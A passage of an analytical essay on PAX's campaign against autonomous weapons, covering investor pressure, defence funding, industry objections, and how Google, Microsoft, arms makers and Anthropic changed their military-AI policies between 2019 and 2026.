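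Other investors are now asking governments for regulation. In *Support the Investor Statement on Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the Stop Killer Robots coalition and the Italian asset manager Etica Funds urge institutional investors to back a joint call for regulation. Triodos Bank, a Dutch bank that does not finance the arms industry, signed in 2026. Its reason was that, without a treaty, investors struggle to tell which companies are involved, because the same AI, robotics and hardware go into commercial products and weapons. If Triodos is right, investors will find it harder to do what PAX wants and act without a treaty.

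General exclusion rules also leave gaps. Many financial firms refuse to invest in "controversial weapons", but the term usually covers arms that treaties already prohibit. A policy from the asset manager Rothschild & Co, quoted in *Defence of Europe as a responsible investment* (2025), covers its funds and managed accounts but not structured products linked to an index. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* reports that at least 182 public and private pension funds have invested in companies developing high-risk AI. Savers and even fund managers may not know this, because the usual ethical screens were not designed to detect military uses of AI.

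Shareholders can put little pressure on many of the companies that worry Slijper most. STM, IAI, AVIC and CASC, all rated high concern, are state-owned. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. Many of the newer AI firms are privately held, which the Business and Human Rights Centre notes puts them beyond traditional shareholder oversight.

### Money flowing into defence

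Meanwhile, much more money has become available to companies that want to build weapons. World military spending rose by 9.4 per cent in 2024, to about 2.7 trillion dollars, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Venture capital for defence technology reached about 49 billion dollars in 2025, up from about 27 billion the year before, according to the data company PitchBook. Most of this money pays for things other than autonomous weapons, but some of the largest sums have gone to the companies that most concern Slijper. Anduril, an American start-up that makes loitering munitions and autonomous combat aircraft, raised 2.5 billion dollars in June 2025 at a valuation of 30.5 billion.

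Established investors have also loosened their rules, mostly in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors, a large German asset manager, opened many of its sustainability-labelled funds to makers of military equipment. A fund can relax its rules on conventional arms and still exclude killer robots, so the trend is compatible with what PAX is asking for. But it weakens the threat of withholding money. A company like Anduril raises capital from people who want it to build autonomous weapons systems, and if a Dutch bank turns it down, it can easily find the money elsewhere.

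## The industry's objections and what companies did between 2019 and 2026

Executives and officials have defended military AI with four main arguments, but none of them addressed Slijper by name. Companies that replied to PAX described their own policies, and no company or outside critic seems to have published a rebuttal to his case. His answers to the four arguments have to be pieced together from what he and PAX wrote for other purposes.

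### Duty to the army and fear of rivals

In October 2018 Brad Smith of Microsoft wrote that the people who defend the United States should have "the nation's best technology, including from Microsoft". He added that companies leaving the military market would lose influence over how armies use new technology. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, goes further in *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, arguing that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to help defend the country that made their industry possible.

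Slijper could accept most of what Smith says, since the 2019 demands did not rule out business with armies, and Smith called for international rules on killer robots in September 2019. The June 2026 demand to stop supplying AI for the use of force until such rules exist conflicts much more directly with Smith's position.

Karp is harder to answer because he wants AI weapons built. Slijper objects that nobody should let a machine decide to kill, whichever country owns it. The war in Ukraine makes this position harder to defend. Both sides jam radio links, so a drone that can finish an attack alone will hit targets that a remotely piloted one would miss. Slijper listed this advantage in 2019, but he offers an invaded army that needs it now only a treaty that its enemy would also have to obey.

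Karp also argues that rivals will build the weapons anyway. He wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. PAX had addressed this argument in its 2019 report on states, which Slijper worked on. In a passage quoted by EWDN, PAX said governments should stop asking how to win an AI arms race and ask "How can we prevent an AI arms race?" This is reasonable advice for governments, which can bind each other by treaty, but a company deciding whether to bid for a contract cannot prevent an arms race. Slijper's only answer for companies is that each refusal strengthens a norm.

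### Who decides, and whether machines aim better

The Pentagon holds that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how armed forces use what they buy. In February 2026, during its dispute with the AI company Anthropic, its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Karp made a similar argument in 2019, when he wrote that technology executives should not make public policy.

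This objection has considerable merit, since few people would want a chief executive to hold a veto over a war that a parliament had approved. Slijper agrees that states have the primary duty, so he wants them to legislate. But until they do, "lawful use" hardly limits autonomy. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. A company that declines to sell for some purpose also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. This reply works best when the company states its terms before signing. Slijper does not say what a company should do if it discovers a forbidden use in the middle of a war, when switching off the software could get soldiers killed.

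The last argument is that autonomy could make attacks more precise. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said in 2021 that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people in identifying targets, and that it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, often compares smart weapons with landmines, which cannot distinguish a school bus from a tank.

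Beenes describes one of PAX's examples, the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a guided missile that can be given an area to search and will then look for anything matching a predefined type of target. Such a missile may be very good at telling a tank from a bus, but that precision does not enable it to judge whether the tank's crew is trying to surrender, or whether destroying the tank is worth the danger to a family sheltering beside it.

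Better software might eventually handle some of those cases too. Slijper's moral objection would remain, but if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human-controlled ones, he would have to argue that human control was worth the additional deaths. He doesn't address that possibility. But no public evidence establishes that autonomous weapons do kill fewer civilians, so the argument from precision is still a hypothesis, as Work said.

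### What the June 2026 report examined

In *When algorithms go to war*, Slijper and his co-authors profile 17 companies, 16 of them American and one, BAE Systems, British. They worked from military contracts and published policies and followed developments until early May 2026. PAX lists the companies in four groups:

- makers of computing hardware: AMD, Cisco, IBM and Nvidia
- suppliers of cloud services, software and generative AI: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX
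- newer defence companies backed by venture capital: Anduril and Palantir
- the five largest arms producers: BAE Systems, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX

PAX deliberately weighted the selection towards the biggest companies and says it is not exhaustive. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a profile, although both were at the centre of that year's main dispute over military AI. The report also covers China only briefly, whereas the 2019 surveys included firms from many countries.

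The 2026 profiles do not repeat the 2019 surveys. Each survey recorded what fifty companies were willing to promise, while the profiles describe what a small group of very large suppliers sells and has published, so the two cannot be combined to give a rate of change. One of PAX and Privacy International's key findings, that "companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines", applies to some prominent companies and not to the industry as a whole.

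The key findings and PAX's summary differ slightly on decision-support systems. According to the key findings, these systems make meaningful human control impossible, while according to the summary they only weaken it. This affects what companies should do. If the systems only weaken control, a supplier could slow them down or give operators more information to check, but if they make it impossible, only withholding the software would help, which is what the authors demand.

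Nine of the companies can at least be followed individually from 2019.

| Company | PAX's 2019 result | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Best practice | Dropped its weapons pledge in 2025; agreed in 2026 to supply AI for classified Pentagon networks |
| Microsoft | High concern | Cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025; agreed in 2026 to supply AI for classified Pentagon networks |
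| Amazon | High concern | Agreed in 2026 to supply AI for classified Pentagon networks |
| Palantir | High concern | Supplies the Maven Smart System; signed a US Army agreement worth up to 10 billion dollars in 2025 |
| Anduril | High concern | First flew its uncrewed fighter, the YFQ-44A, in 2025 |
| BAE Systems | Answered that it supported "human input" | Demonstrated an autonomous submarine, Herne, in 2024 |
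| Lockheed Martin | High concern | Unveiled an uncrewed combat aircraft, Vectis, in 2025 |
| Northrop Grumman | Medium concern | Unveiled an uncrewed combat aircraft, Project Talon, in 2025 |
| RTX (Raytheon in 2019) | High concern | Supplies autonomy software for another uncrewed fighter, the YFQ-42A |

All nine do more military work involving AI or autonomy than they did in 2019, but that does not make their products lethal autonomous weapons. For example, the US Air Force says a person will authorise any use of weapons by its uncrewed fighters, though outsiders cannot yet tell how much time or information that person will have.

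### Google rewrites its pledge

When PAX announced the 2019 technology survey, it said that Google "leads the way among large tech companies" in putting proper safeguards in place. That judgement rested heavily on Google's 2018 AI Principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue. Besides weapons, the list ruled out surveillance that violates international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

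On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. In the new principles it promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should build AI that supports national security. Their argument combines two of the industry's objections, duty to one's country and fear of rivals.

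Google was already moving towards military business before it changed its pledge. It signed the Nimbus contract with Israel in 2021 and joined the Pentagon's shared cloud contract in 2022. The wording of the old pledge left room for both.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each, and in December it made Google's Gemini models available to its staff. In April 2026 *The Information* reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and so would have no contractual means of enforcing that limit.

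Other companies loosened their rules in the same period. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and that November Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, joined five other robot makers in 2022 in pledging not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. SoftBank owned Boston Dynamics when PAX gave SoftBank its best grade, and has since sold the company to Hyundai.

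Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Slijper asked companies for public commitments but did not ask them to make these hard to withdraw, for instance by promising customers or shareholders a vote before any change. Publishing the pledge did allow journalists to notice within hours that Google had removed it.

### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

Microsoft's case is the best available test of a contract clause like the one Slijper recommends. It concerned surveillance rather than autonomous weapons, but policing a customer is equally difficult in both.

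In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of enormous numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Much of the data was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said that officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes in Gaza.

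Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Earlier that year it had reviewed its work for the Israeli defence ministry and said it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the articles it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new inquiry. On 25 September Smith told staff that the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled those services but kept other contracts with the ministry, including cybersecurity work.

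Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records and correspondence and had not looked at the customer's data, out of respect for the customer's privacy. A cloud company can see how much storage a customer rents but usually not what the customer keeps there. Although Microsoft had a policy, it needed journalists with sources inside the unit to discover the breach.

The clause gave Microsoft grounds to act, and its decision was unusual for a large technology company dealing with an allied army. But the decision may have had little effect on the surveillance. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

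### New owners for the best-practice arms makers

Two of the four arms makers that Slijper graded best practice have new owners. In 2023 EDGE, a defence group owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, bought a majority stake in Milrem, the Estonian maker of the THeMIS robot. EDGE makes loitering munitions, the kind of weapon that concerned Slijper most. In 2024 the United Arab Emirates ordered 60 of Milrem's robotic vehicles, many of them armed. Milrem had assured Slijper in 2019 that it chose partners who shared its values, but EDGE may now influence that choice.

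Volvo sold Arquus to the Belgian company John Cockerill in 2024. The sale looks less significant because the French army, whose policy Arquus had cited, is still a main customer. But John Cockerill makes gun turrets, so the new group can produce both an armoured vehicle and its weapon.

QinetiQ and Leonardo remained independent. In 2025 Leonardo set up a joint venture with the Turkish company Baykar to build drones in Italy. None of the four companies is known to have withdrawn what it told Slijper, but the 2026 report profiles none of them, so PAX has not publicly checked whether the assurances still hold. A policy that one board approved does not automatically bind a new owner. Slijper's recommendations would be stronger if he also asked companies to write the commitment into the terms of a sale.

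### Anthropic refuses alone

Anthropic had worked willingly with the Pentagon before the dispute. Its AI model, Claude, ran on classified networks through Palantir and Amazon's cloud. The company insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Slijper had written in 2019 that companies must "clearly articulate where they draw the line", and Anthropic did so when it risked losing a major contract.

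In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not remove its limits on use. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the evening of 27 February to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, or declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems.

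Amodei refused on the 26th, for reasons that differed from Slijper's. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough for them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve it. His objection would no longer apply if AI became reliable enough.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the label. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night and published a clause barring its AI from directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That limit is much weaker than the one Anthropic lost its contract over, because no law bans such weapons and the Pentagon writes its own policy. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had already accepted the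 Pentagon's terms. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements covering its classified networks with companies including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but not Anthropic.

Anthropic sued in March. It had to bring two cases because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges under one of them must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports her finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, she found that the government was punishing the company for publicly criticising the government's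 position in the contract negotiations.

Her order left the Pentagon free to drop Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not respond to a supplier's refusal by telling military contractors to end unrelated business with the supplier. Slijper could give the Pentagon a similar reply, that the company sets conditions on what it sells and the government decides whether to buy.

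On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label under the second law, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One judge dissented, and Anthropic said it was weighing its options. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Anthropic still had a judgment that the wider campaign against it was illegal, but it remained shut out of military contracts.

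The refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI for long, because several competitors were ready to replace Claude. This fits the argument about rivals, except that the rivals were other American companies. Anthropic's limits did not keep Claude out of targeting either. The *Washington Post* reported that the US military used Claude within the Maven Smart System to help select targets in Iran in the first days of the war there, just after the ban. That use was compatible with both of Anthropic's limits and with Slijper's 2019 demands, provided people effectively decided on the strikes, but it would violate his 2026 demand.

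Anthropic survived commercially, and its refusal made competitors explain their own terms in public. In March 2026 Microsoft, which Slijper had publicly challenged in 2019, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Its spokesperson said that everyone wanted to ensure AI did not start a war without human control. The statement was not a promise to refuse a contract, but it went further than what Microsoft had told PAX.

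If all the leading AI companies had jointly insisted on Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have had far more trouble replacing them. It might also have used the Defense Production Act to override their refusal. A joint refusal can make autonomous weapons harder to build, but a government can still override it with such powers. This supports Slijper's view that company policies are no substitute for law.

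### PAX's part in these changes

It is hard to find evidence that PAX influenced any of these decisions. Google published its weapons pledge after staff protests, more than a year before the technology survey, and later gave competition between countries as a reason for dropping the pledge. Microsoft acted on newspaper reports. Anthropic cited the reliability of its models and the rights of Americans as reasons for its limits, and did not mention PAX.

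QinetiQ is a more plausible case of PAX's influence, because its board had approved a policy very similar to the one Slijper wanted by the time the company answered him. But QinetiQ did not say what had prompted the policy, and companies had been discussing such policies since at least 2015, when thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. To show that it had influenced a company, PAX would need evidence such as a dated draft, or a manager's account of a policy that changed after PAX's letter arrived.

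Russia's invasion of Ukraine, larger defence budgets and a US government that demanded unrestricted use all pushed companies to loosen their restrictions, and some might have done so faster without public scrutiny. The general loosening therefore does not prove that the surveys failed. The clearest case of an institution adopting what PAX asked for is the exclusion policy of NIBC, a bank that finances companies but does not make weapons or software.
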